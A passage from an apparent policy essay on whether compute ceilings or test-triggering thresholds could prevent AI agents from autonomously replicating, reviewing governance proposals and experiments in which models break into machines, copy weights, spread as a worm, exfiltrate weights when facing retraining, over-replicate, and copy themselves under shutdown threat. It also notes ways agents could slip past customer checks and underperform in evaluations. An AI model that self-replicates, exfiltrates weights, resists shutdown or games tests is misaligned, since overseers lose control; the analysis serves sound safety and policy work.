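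The critics have not found a better measure than training compute. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the alternatives and found problems with all of them. A model's parameter count is harder to monitor than its training compute, nobody has an objective way to measure the quality of training data, and architecture is hard to express as a number. PauseAI, a campaign group, would include expected capabilities in its threshold, but admits that they are hard to predict.

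The critics would therefore keep the compute threshold but change what happens when a developer exceeds it. The EU AI Act already works roughly this way, and the European Commission can impose the Act's stricter duties on a model below the threshold if it finds the model as capable as those above it.

Mistakes also do less harm with a filter than with a ceiling. If regulators set a filter too low, a developer has to run some unnecessary tests, whereas if they set a ceiling too low, nobody gets the model. Regulators can therefore leave a generous margin for post-training, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests an even lower threshold for open models, which other people can train further and nobody can withdraw. But regulators cannot lower the threshold indefinitely, because somebody has to test the models that exceed it. Only two models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017,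 but more than 200 had by the time the article appeared.

### Guarding the places where copies run

A model is trained once, but an escaped agent needs computers for as long as it runs, and every server it rents gives someone a chance to notice it.

Cloud companies could start by checking who their customers are. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that American providers do this, as banks have to. According to Scholefield and colleagues, providers would report information about each customer, its staff and its intended use of the chips, and flag any customer that fits the government's high-risk profile.

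The United States came closest to requiring such customer checks in a January 2024 draft rule, issued under President Biden's since-revoked executive order. The draft covered only foreign customers who were training large models, so it would have missed an escaped agent running a finished model on a few rented GPUs under an American name. A rule against replication would have to cover even very small customers who only run models. That would be far more work for providers and more intrusive for their customers, and an agent could still pass the check by using a human accomplice.

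Identity checks also do nothing about stolen computing power, because an agent that breaks into a company's servers uses the company's own account. Many of the monitoring methods that Scholefield and colleagues list, such as satellite images, infrared sensors and records of energy use, are for finding undeclared data centres, so they would be of little use against an agent hiding in a known one. The owner of the servers would have a better chance of noticing the agent, since it would be using chips that nobody in the company had requested. Software built into the chips could detect unauthorised activity, but it needs more research and might require companies to refit or replace their existing chips.

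The *Appendixes* to the essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) propose that any tightly connected cluster able to perform 10^18 operations per second should need regular approval from a remote controller to keep computing. The controller would receive data about the cluster's work. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, this threshold equals about 1,000 H100 chips. A copy of a self-replicating AI could run on far fewer, so governments would need to set a much lower limit to cover it.

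Weight security applies before an agent escapes. A proprietary model that cannot extract its own weights cannot set up an independent copy of itself, although it could still install a weaker open-weight model elsewhere. Many treaty proposals would require developers above a compute threshold to meet security standards, and Scholefield and colleagues would have accredited auditors check compliance, much as American regulators inspect the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The strongest models are proprietary, so good security would contain the most capable potential replicators. But it has to withstand the best state hackers, which is currently impossible according to the RAND report cited by Anthropic.

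### Making society harder to exploit

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) makes a broader case for accepting that capable models will spread. The three researchers, who are starting a non-profit called STABL, expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a range of defences beyond aligning models and keeping them out of the wrong hands. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences and want to make it central.

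They reason that bottlenecks in people and organisations, more than AI capabilities, will set the pace at which AI changes society. In their view, some of the industry's strongest critics share its leaders' belief that superintelligence would overcome these bottlenecks, and so concentrate on slowing AI progress.

Kapoor and colleagues do not discuss replication, but their argument applies well to it. An escaped agent needs customers, a way to receive payments and somewhere to run. Marketplaces, banks and cloud companies can block it from getting these, and all of them can become harder to deceive. Better fraud detection would be worth paying for even if no agent ever escaped, because human criminals use the same routes. Governments could also begin this work without guessing how much training compute produces ARA.

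The three researchers also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In one of their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier agents. Keeping a business running while people try to shut it down is an open-ended task too, so high benchmark scores may overstate how close models are to managing it.

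The essay proposes a research programme rather than tested defences, and does not show which measures would stop a capable agent. It also acknowledges that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time, so a government could agree with most of the essay and still want a temporary ceiling.

The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a serious attempt to keep powerful models from spreading would be ineffective and would damage people's freedom. She is writing about people who misuse AI, but her objection applies especially strongly to a ban on possessing existing models, such as Miotti's. A limit on new training would be less intrusive because inspectors could concentrate on chips.

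Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* treats prevention, response and resilience as layers of one defence. Prevention keeps a dangerous system from being deployed, response stops it from gaining widespread power, and resilience limits the damage if it does. A training-compute ceiling is a form of prevention, while shutting down an escaped agent's servers is a form of response.

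### How supporters of a ceiling can reply

Controls on running models have to work everywhere for as long as the copies exist. Data centres can move to countries with looser rules, and customers can rent them from abroad. If companies rented out ten million AI chips worldwide and providers with 2% of them did not check their customers, agents shut out everywhere else would still have 200,000 chips available. Sceptics of the ARA threat might call that a success, since the agents would be confined to a small part of the market. Supporters of a ceiling would object that the agents could stay there indefinitely and look for ways around the checks.

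Without a ceiling, the agents would also become more capable, because developers would keep publishing stronger weights. Checks that stop an agent built on a 2026 model may not stop one built on a 2028 model. A ceiling would hold the agents' underlying models near their level when it took effect. Defenders would then mainly have to keep up with better scaffolds and further training, rather than with a new generation of models every few months.

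Defenders could use stronger models too, and it is unclear which side would gain more. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for an AI safety treaty, points out that many alignment projects seem to assume defence will beat offence, but that researchers have done little to check this. Until they do, a ceiling has the advantage of not depending on which side would gain more.

A ceiling also needs lasting cooperation, and a lower ceiling needs more of it. The hidden cluster of 100 H100 chips that could reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days would need about 32 years to reach 10^26, so inspectors enforcing a 10^26 ceiling could concentrate on large sites. Inspectors enforcing a 10^24 ceiling would have to search for small clusters all over the world, which is not much easier than searching for escaped agents. The supporters' reply is therefore strongest for a high ceiling, but the strict treaty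 drafts propose a low one.

### A compute line that triggers tests

Governments could also combine the two approaches. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" in which passing a compute threshold would trigger oversight, but development could be stopped only because of the model's risks. National AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide what counts towards it. The treaty would cover civilian and military models, and its drafters think it would need both the United States and China to work.

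Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to test for loss of control in general and mention ARA only in a footnote, as one of several capabilities linked to it. But the institutes could easily make ARA one of their tests. The process would then work like this:

1. A developer plans a training run above the threshold, and its cloud provider reports the computing power it uses.
2. During training, an institute tests the model at agreed intervals, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers.
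3. The institute checks whether the model still clearly fails at some essential part of ARA, such as earning money or keeping its servers.
4. If the institute is not convinced that the risk is acceptable, the government makes the developer pause.

Suppose the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, a developer plans a run of 10^26, and the institute tests the model at the threshold and each time its training compute doubles. The institute would run seven tests during training and one on the finished model. If the model gained the ability just after one test, the developer could almost double the training compute before the next. More frequent tests would reduce this risk but would cost more and interrupt the run more often.

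The conditional treaty would allow a large model that cannot replicate, whereas a ceiling would ban it. But the treaty relies heavily on tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe, and a model might deliberately do badly in them. Scholefield and colleagues therefore suggest that institutes could also ask for a safety case showing that the risk stays below a set figure. American nuclear regulators, for instance, aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody can yet calculate the risk of an AI system's escape nearly that precisely.

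A pause also comes only after the weights exist, so the security audits required by the treaty are essential to preventing ARA. Neither the treaty nor a ceiling would recall Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the treaty's customer checks might help providers find copies of it.

Aguirre adds a hard limit on top of the tests. Models that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would need approval before training and a safety case before anyone could use them. The safety case would have to cover security, controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove. Such models would be illegal above 10^27 FLOP of training compute, or 10^20 operations per second when running, until countries agreed to lift the cap. The running limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100 chips, so it would restrain a vast AI system but not a modest population of escaped copies. The training limit is twice the compute used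 to train Grok 4 and 1,000 times the ceiling that MIRI's researchers propose. If training a model capable of ARA takes less than 10^27 FLOP, preventing ARA would depend almost entirely on the tests.

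## How close tested models have come

In three years, AI models have gone from failing most replication tasks to breaking into weakly protected machines and starting working copies there. None of the main tests shows a model paying for its own computers or keeping them while someone tries to take them away.

Early results were reassuring. In the 2023 pilot by Kinniment and colleagues, four simple agents completed only the easiest of twelve tasks. Google DeepMind and OpenAI later ran similar tests on Gemini 1.0, o1 and o3-mini, and in February 2025 OpenAI still reported that its model could complete only a few key steps.

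### Copying to a machine that is already open

A team at Fudan University reported self-copying with two models in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), and then tested 32 systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 produced a working copy at least once. The two best, built on Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded seven times out of ten. A system built on Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times.

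The true number of capable systems may be higher than 11. A system with a 10% chance of success per trial will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), so some of the other 21 may be capable but have failed by chance. Systems tended to succeed more often if their models scored higher on LiveBench, a public benchmark of general abilities such as reasoning and coding. The correlation was 0.69, and no model with an average score below about 39 succeeded.

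Sceptics doubted that the systems had crossed any meaningful line. The instructions contained the key for logging in to the second device, which was a container on the same physical server. The folder the agent had to copy already held scripts for starting the model and the agent software. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without AI, and people can usually stop them by patching the flaw they rely on, because a virus cannot learn to do anything else. The experiment gave no reason to think the copies would have been harder to shut down than a virus or could have improved themselves.

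The systems still had to do more than run a script, because the team had deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list. The agent had to notice what was missing and install it. In one successful run, Qwen2.5-72B started with a vague three-step plan and filled in the details over 32 rounds of planning and action. Small open models could already complete this moderately long system administration task.

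The companies' results conflict less with the Fudan team's than they appear to, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind required some steps that the Fudan team simplified. OpenAI's tests included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and Google DeepMind's included starting a machine on a real cloud service. So by early 2025, models could copy themselves to a machine that someone had given them access to.

### Testing the steps separately

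The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models for its first published *RepliBench* results. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families. It did the same on the hardest version of 9 of the 20 families.

The models did well where a task had a clear interface, such as ordering a suitable machine from a cloud company or sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But all of them failed the identity check, mostly because their identity documents were crude. AISI concluded that an agent would have great difficulty using ordinary banks without human help, though it expected better image generators to raise the scores soon.

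The models also struggled to set up a lasting copy of an agent from scratch. The scripts probably explain the contrast with the Fudan results, since AISI's agents had to build much more of the installation themselves. In the recursive task, the copy then had to do the same.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 task families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded at less than 5% of these tasks, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. But the tasks are simplified, and AISI thought that models were still unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. The best models were strongest at getting computing power and money, and weakest at installing themselves and keeping access.

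Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) compared the two sets of results in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three raters judged how well each study measured the ability to replicate autonomously, how much of that ability it covered and how far its results would apply in the real world. They counted the second Fudan experiment as weak evidence that models have the ability and *RepliBench* as weak evidence that they don't. Under their rules, a conflict of this kind makes the overall evidence "speculative".

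That verdict probably overstates the conflict. A system that can copy itself when it has a login may still be unable to get one, so both studies may well be right. Uuk and colleagues similarly call the studies complementary, since *RepliBench* covers many separate steps and the Fudan team tested fewer steps in sequence. Their review covers only models released up to mid-2025 and includes neither of the 2026 hacking experiments.

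### Copying without an instruction to copy

In most of these tests, researchers told the agent to replicate. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether models would do it on their own. They had 21 models run an online service on a cluster of machines and never mentioned replication. In the first scenario, demand rose until the service slowed down. In the second, which also appears in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an automated process kept removing copies of the service to save resources. Each model had ten trials per scenario.

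The main measure was overuse, the share of trials in which the agent started more copies than the job needed. When demand rose, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both restored the service in all ten trials. Claude started 20 copies in total and never started too many, while Qwen started 66 and overshot in every trial. In the second scenario, Claude started too many copies in nine of ten trials and Qwen did so in none. Overall, Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

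"Replication" here means only that the agent started more copies of its own service. It had permission to manage the cluster and could do this with an ordinary administrative command. The proprietary models ran on their developers' servers throughout, so none of them copied its weights. In the second scenario, the agent also had instructions to keep the service available, and Zhang and colleagues counted a move to a new, separate deployment as successful completion of the task. An agent that moved may have been trying to survive, or it may just have been carrying out the task. The results are better evidence that the agents used resources carelessly than that they wanted to escape.

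Two variations on the first scenario come closer to testing disobedience. When Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to use any cluster resources, OpenAI's o4-mini started copies in two of ten trials, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped completely. The paper's text says that all the Claude models complied, but its table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 still started copies in all ten trials. Adding a threat to shut the agent down if it failed raised o4-mini's count from two trials to three. Zhang and colleagues see this as a worrying sign of self-preservation, but one extra trial out of ten could easily be chance.

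The Fudan team also recorded at least one case in which a system working on an unrelated task came across a plan to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents about a plan to retrain it to obey harmful requests. According to Air and colleagues, the model then copied out its own weights, within the test, in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

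All these experimenters built situations in which copying was an obvious way to reach a goal. AISI reported no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, even as their scores rose. Both findings can be true, because a model may copy itself in such situations and never do so otherwise.

### Breaking in before copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published the first test that required a model to break into a machine before installing a working copy there. The proprietary models installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves.

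| Model | Weights it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 85 | 0% |
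| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The Claude models had more trouble getting the copy to work than breaking in. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in every run in which it did not refuse, and usually copied the weights, but the copy answered requests in only 16% of these runs. Three months later, Opus 4.6 raised this to 81%. AISI had found in 2025 that installation was one of the weakest areas, but within a year at least one model was good at it on easy targets.

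The 81% is less alarming as a measure of self-replication, because a chain that began with Opus 4.6 would continue with Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19% of the runs it did not refuse. The result for Qwen3.6-27B is arguably more important, because that model copied its own weights and ran on a single chip. It also matched GPT-5.4's rate, although the samples are small and the two models used different scaffolds.

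Copies could still spread at a success rate of one in three. A copy that attacks more than three suitable machines before somebody removes it will leave more than one successor on average. At a 19% success rate, it would need to attack more than five.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step. At the third, it refused in 327 of 421 runs and succeeded in 6% of the rest. Each step used different targets, so the decline in success rate may have little to do with the copying. Refusals like those at the third step would slow a copy that nobody had fine-tuned to comply.

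In the most striking demonstration, researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first. The model broke into the second machine, installed itself, passed on the instruction and started the new copy, which did the same to the third. The chain reached the fourth machine after 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per step, and the researchers then stopped it. The run shows that such a chain is possible, but if the model had a one-in-three chance of succeeding at each of the three steps, only about one chain in 27 would get that far.

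In some runs, especially with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine, without anyone suggesting it. Blocking large transfers between machines would therefore not necessarily stop a model with public weights from being copied.

Besides having planted weaknesses and no defenders, the targets were easier than most real ones because each stored a login where an intruder could find it, and the agent knew each target's address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines on the open internet that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model, but they did not test whether their agents could do this. The agents also did not earn any money.

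### A worm in a sealed network

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a test in which an agent had to find its own way around a larger network. The agent was a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, but this one used an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single chip, to work out how to attack each machine it found. The researchers released it 15 times into a sealed network of 33 virtual machines, for a week each time.

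On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines and started copies of its agent on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The worm gained full control of a machine in only 44% of attempts, but it spread through most of the network because the copies kept retrying machines that had resisted earlier attempts. A low success rate in a test that allows only one attempt is therefore not very reassuring.

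Most of these copies were incomplete. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have a chip capable of running the model, and copies on the other machines had to send their questions elsewhere. In the main experiment, the researchers supplied the model to all copies from a shared pool of chips outside the test network. In a separate test, the worm also had to install the model, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers' scaffold also included special tools for installing copies, because the model made too many mistakes without them.

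The network was easier to attack than a real company's. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers deliberately did not let the worm try to hide, and it took about five days to reach half the machines. A well-run company might easily notice it in that time. Guan and colleagues nevertheless call self-sustaining AI-driven threats a present capability. That is fair for a network without defenders, where the worm could take the computing power it needed without paying for it, but the worm might not last in a network where people were looking for it.

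The worm adapted to some extent. Three of the machines had weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended, and the agent received published information about them while it was running. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It also changed its own code several times after failed attempts, so the researchers kept all their containment measures outside the machines the worm could reach.

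### Time horizons

METR's evidence is less direct. In November 2025, METR judged that agents with time horizons below 20 hours would still fall short of rogue replication. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. A year of growth at that rate would take the 2.7-hour horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model METR tested in 2025, to

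2.7 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 27 hours.

The two figures agree partly by luck, because they come from different sets of tasks. The newer tasks are harder, and METR could hardly have measured 27 hours with the old ones. When it combined the best result any model had achieved on each old task into a single imaginary agent, that agent's horizon was only about 10 hours.

METR's reassurance no longer covers the best models. Because METR had not said what horizon would be enough for replication, the new figure does not show whether these models have passed that level or are still well short of it.

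A 50% success rate is also a low standard for an agent that a single bad mistake could expose. METR fits a curve to each model's results, and a curve of this general type is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which gives a b of roughly 0.82. If b is the same for a model with a 27-hour horizon, the model would succeed 80% of the time on five-hour tasks and 95% of the time on 45-minute tasks. It would still fail one 45-minute task in twenty. Many failures would do no harm, since an agent can retry a broken installation. It may not get a second chance after a suspicious payment.

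Nobody in these tasks is working against the agent either, and METR observed in 2025 that agents did better on such benchmarks than in real life. Some could solve programming problems that take a person an hour but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Agents have become much more capable since then, but a gap between benchmark and real-world performance would affect any estimate of survival that relies on a time horizon.

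METR's examples of tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours included setting up a language model service that keeps working when hardware fails. An agent would need a very similar service to maintain its own copies. A model with a 27-hour horizon might succeed in setting one up about half the time, so at least one technical obstacle to a lasting population of copies has probably become much smaller.

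### The parts that remain undemonstrated

Earning money is the most obvious gap. AISI's agents persuaded simulated people to hand over money, but none of the experiments required an agent to find work, get paid and cover its own costs for any length of time. Guan and colleagues' worm took computing power instead of paying for it. That may be a realistic alternative, but an agent that relies on it survives only until the owners notice.

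None of the replication experiments had defenders who tried to find and remove the copies. The closest evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents of that period could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company (quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*). This finding offers only limited reassurance about escaped copies, because an agent on rented machines outside the company would face different investigators, who might know less about it and have less control over its computers.

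In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that models had shown abilities related to persistence only in certain laboratory settings, and still could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The finding on identity checks may already be out of date, since AISI had expected quick progress there.

Nobody has shown a proprietary model taking its own weights from a well-protected server and setting up a copy elsewhere. The models AISI tested had trouble with the more realistic protections, and in the Palisade experiment Claude and GPT copied Qwen's weights rather than their own.

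No test has shown a model adapting over months, either. The worm's longest runs lasted a week, in a network with no active defenses. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested other ways for a model to reproduce, because exact copies cannot evolve. Hintze asked AI models to write a program that trains a tiny new model to reproduce the same program, so that copying errors could be inherited. Five of nine flagship models and two of seven medium-sized open-weight models wrote one that worked for at least two generations, but none of 18 smaller models did.

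Hintze's tiny models can, in principle, evolve. In the simplest version, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every change was fatal because it broke the program. Other versions survived some changes, passed them on and improved under selection. With Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest real language models, a parent could pass on only part of its knowledge to its offspring, and this took billions of tokens and days of computing. Hintze concludes that reproducing a large model in this way is technically and economically infeasible for now, but did not test copies with fine-tuned weights.

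The published tests also lag behind the models. The newest models that Air and colleagues tested date from early 2026, and by November Hintze was using Claude Opus 5.5 to write code. Given the jump from 16% to 81% between two versions of Opus, we can't assume that newer models will fail where older ones did.

This makes it harder to set a ceiling at a level where models still clearly fail at some essential part of ARA. Open-weight agents can now copy themselves to easy targets. The main parts they might still fail at are earning enough money to keep running and surviving efforts to stop them. Experimenters have barely tested either with agents operating on their own for long, so the ceiling's drafters would need new tests before they could point to a clear failure.

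## Whether the ability can be tied to a training-compute figure

Even if drafters had a test that models clearly failed, they would still need to know how much training compute a model needs to pass it. Nobody appears to have published such a figure for ARA, or even for self-copying. Researchers can predict some things about a model from its training compute, but the predictions are less reliable for things closer to what an agent does.

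### From prediction error to useful work

A scaling law usually has the form

L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, and C is the training compute. E is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used. Researchers find A and α by fitting the curve to small training runs. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the error above E. Developers can often use the fitted curve to forecast the loss of a large run quite well.

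The loss is an average over all kinds of text, from recipes to computer code. A model could become much better at repairing a broken installation while its loss hardly changed, because very little of the text is about that. Researchers therefore have to work out separately how the loss relates to particular abilities.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study of scaling and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, or followed no clear trend.

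The text used to measure loss also mattered. On one question-answering test, models trained on the web collection RedPajama seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, C4, when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve faster. The models were small by current standards, and Lourie and colleagues think better methods might make such forecasts more reliable.

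*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's scores by learning from the records of many earlier training runs. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a conventional curve. But the network needs the model's scores from earlier in the same run. It could therefore help an inspector decide whether to pause a run, but would be much less useful to a drafter choosing a ceiling for models that nobody has started to train. It would also have little information to forecast from if a model had so far scored zero on every replication test.

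Even good forecasts of benchmark scores would leave a gap between benchmarks and real tasks. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Its results page *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives a small Alibaba model from February 2026 a score of 144, and *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (Jul 2025)* gives a much larger Alibaba model 143. Despite these nearly equal scores, the larger model answered 40% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, and the smaller one answered 20%.

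The two Qwen models also differed on Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a simulated business. The smaller model scored $463 and the larger one −$11, while the best model from any company scored $16,843. This test probably matters more for ARA than most of the others in the index, because a replicating agent has to pay for its computers. A drafter who relied on the index would have treated the two Qwen models as equally able to earn money.

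### A chain of steps

Replication adds a further difficulty because an agent has to complete many steps in a row. If it succeeds at each of n steps with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole chain with probability

P = p^n

If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each step of a ten-step task, it completes the whole task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. Steady progress in the reliability of each step can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability.

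This makes it hard to choose a ceiling even when progress is smooth. Suppose an agent fails 40% of steps when its model is trained with 10^22 FLOP, and every tenfold increase in training compute halves the failure rate. These values are invented, but others would give a similar pattern.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
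| 10^22 | 60% | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| 10^23 | 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 10^24 | 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 10^25 | 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 10^26 | 97.5% | 78% | 60% |

Drafters who wanted to ban models that succeed more than half the time would set the ceiling at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the ten-step chain and almost ten times higher for the twenty-step chain. But replication has no natural number of steps. Air and colleagues counted eight milestones, the AI Security Institute used 20 families of tasks, and an agent that has to earn money for months would face far more steps than either of those counts.

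The formula is also too simple for most real agents. An agent that could retry each failed step once would raise its per-step reliability from 80% to 96%, and its chance of finishing all ten steps from 11% to 66%.

The steps also differ in difficulty. In the Palisade experiment, Qwen3.6-35B gained full control of the target machine in 81% of its runs, compared with 58% for Qwen3.6-27B. But only about one in six of the 35B model's break-ins led to a working copy, compared with more than half of the 27B model's. Overall, the 35B model produced a working copy in 13% of runs and the 27B model in 33%, so a forecast based on hacking scores would have ranked them in the wrong order.

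The larger Qwen3.5-122B lost most of its chances when it had to hand the copying over to a second agent. It gained full control in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but according to Air and colleagues, only about 40% of the second agents found the model's files. A weakness in the scaffold may partly explain this. If so, a better handover could raise the success rate without any change in training compute.

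### The copying models measured against 10^24 FLOP

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP that Miotti and MIRI's researchers propose can at least be compared with models that have copied themselves. Rearranging the usual formula gives the number of tokens a developer could use before reaching it:

maximum training tokens = 10^24 / (6 × active parameters)

A model with 3 billion active parameters could train on about 56 trillion tokens, and one with 10 billion could train on about 17 trillion. A dense model with 27 billion parameters, which uses all of them for every token, could train on only about 6 trillion.

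Alibaba puts the number of active parameters in the names of its sparse models, so Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. The company does not appear to have published training-token counts for Qwen3.5 or Qwen3.6. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes 36 trillion tokens for all the Qwen3 models, the previous generation. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, use the same count to estimate the compute of the Qwen3.5 models, but warn that the real totals may be higher.

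| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP | Compute at 36 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Working copies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 56 trillion | 6.5 × 10^23 | 0 of 25 | 0–13% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 56 trillion | 6.5 × 10^23 | 4 of 31 | 5–29% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 17 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 9 of 47 | 10–33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 6 trillion | 5.8 × 10^24 | 16 of 48 | 22–47% |

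The last column gives the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with each result, leaving out refusals.

On this estimate, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B used about two-thirds of the permitted compute. The two larger models would exceed the ceiling even if Alibaba had trained them on only half as many tokens as Qwen3. Qwen2.5-14B, which copied itself to an open machine in three of the Fudan team's ten trials, also exceeded the ceiling, at about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

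The estimate for the model below the ceiling is the least certain. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* covers the launch of the smaller Qwen3.5 models, and an earlier Decoder article reports that Alibaba said it used considerably more data for Qwen3.5 than for its predecessor. Using 54% more data would bring a model with 3 billion active parameters up to the ceiling. Alibaba had already doubled its training tokens between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. If it doubled them again for Qwen3.5, training the model took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the ceiling.

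Reinforcement learning adds more compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for each token the model writes when attempting a task, six for learning from it, and two more if developers compare the result with a reference copy of the model. At ten operations per parameter, Alibaba would have needed nearly 12 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning to take Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to the ceiling. That seems unlikely, so the amount of pre-training data is the larger uncertainty. The model was probably under the ceiling, but an inspector would need Alibaba's records to be sure.

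The newer model copied itself to a deliberately weak machine in four of 31 runs, which is enough to show that it can. This is much weaker evidence that it is better at copying itself than its predecessor, which failed in all 25 of its runs. If the two models were equally able, all four successes would fall to the newer one by chance about 9% of the time. The difference in hacking is more convincing, because the older model gained full control in 36% of its runs and the newer one in 81%, and chance would very rarely produce so large a gap.

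Within each generation, the model with more training compute did better. This is some support for using compute as a rough guide, although the ranges overlap. The compute estimates also all assume the same number of tokens, so they rank the models by active parameters. Between generations, a model with roughly the same compute went from making no copies to making a few. A ceiling based on tests of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would have been out of date as soon as Alibaba released the next version.

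GPT-5 produced no working copies, although its training compute was almost certainly far above the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. (OpenAI has not published a figure, but GPT-4 had already passed 10^25.) Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which was probably under the ceiling, did produce working copies. The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-5 used a different scaffold and had to install larger weights.

None of this gives a compute figure for ARA. The results suggest only that a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is too high to prevent self-copying in easy conditions. A model might need much more compute to support itself, or it might mainly need more practice at long tasks, which developers could provide through reinforcement learning. The experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities because they stop when the copy answers a request.

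### How quickly the figure goes out of date

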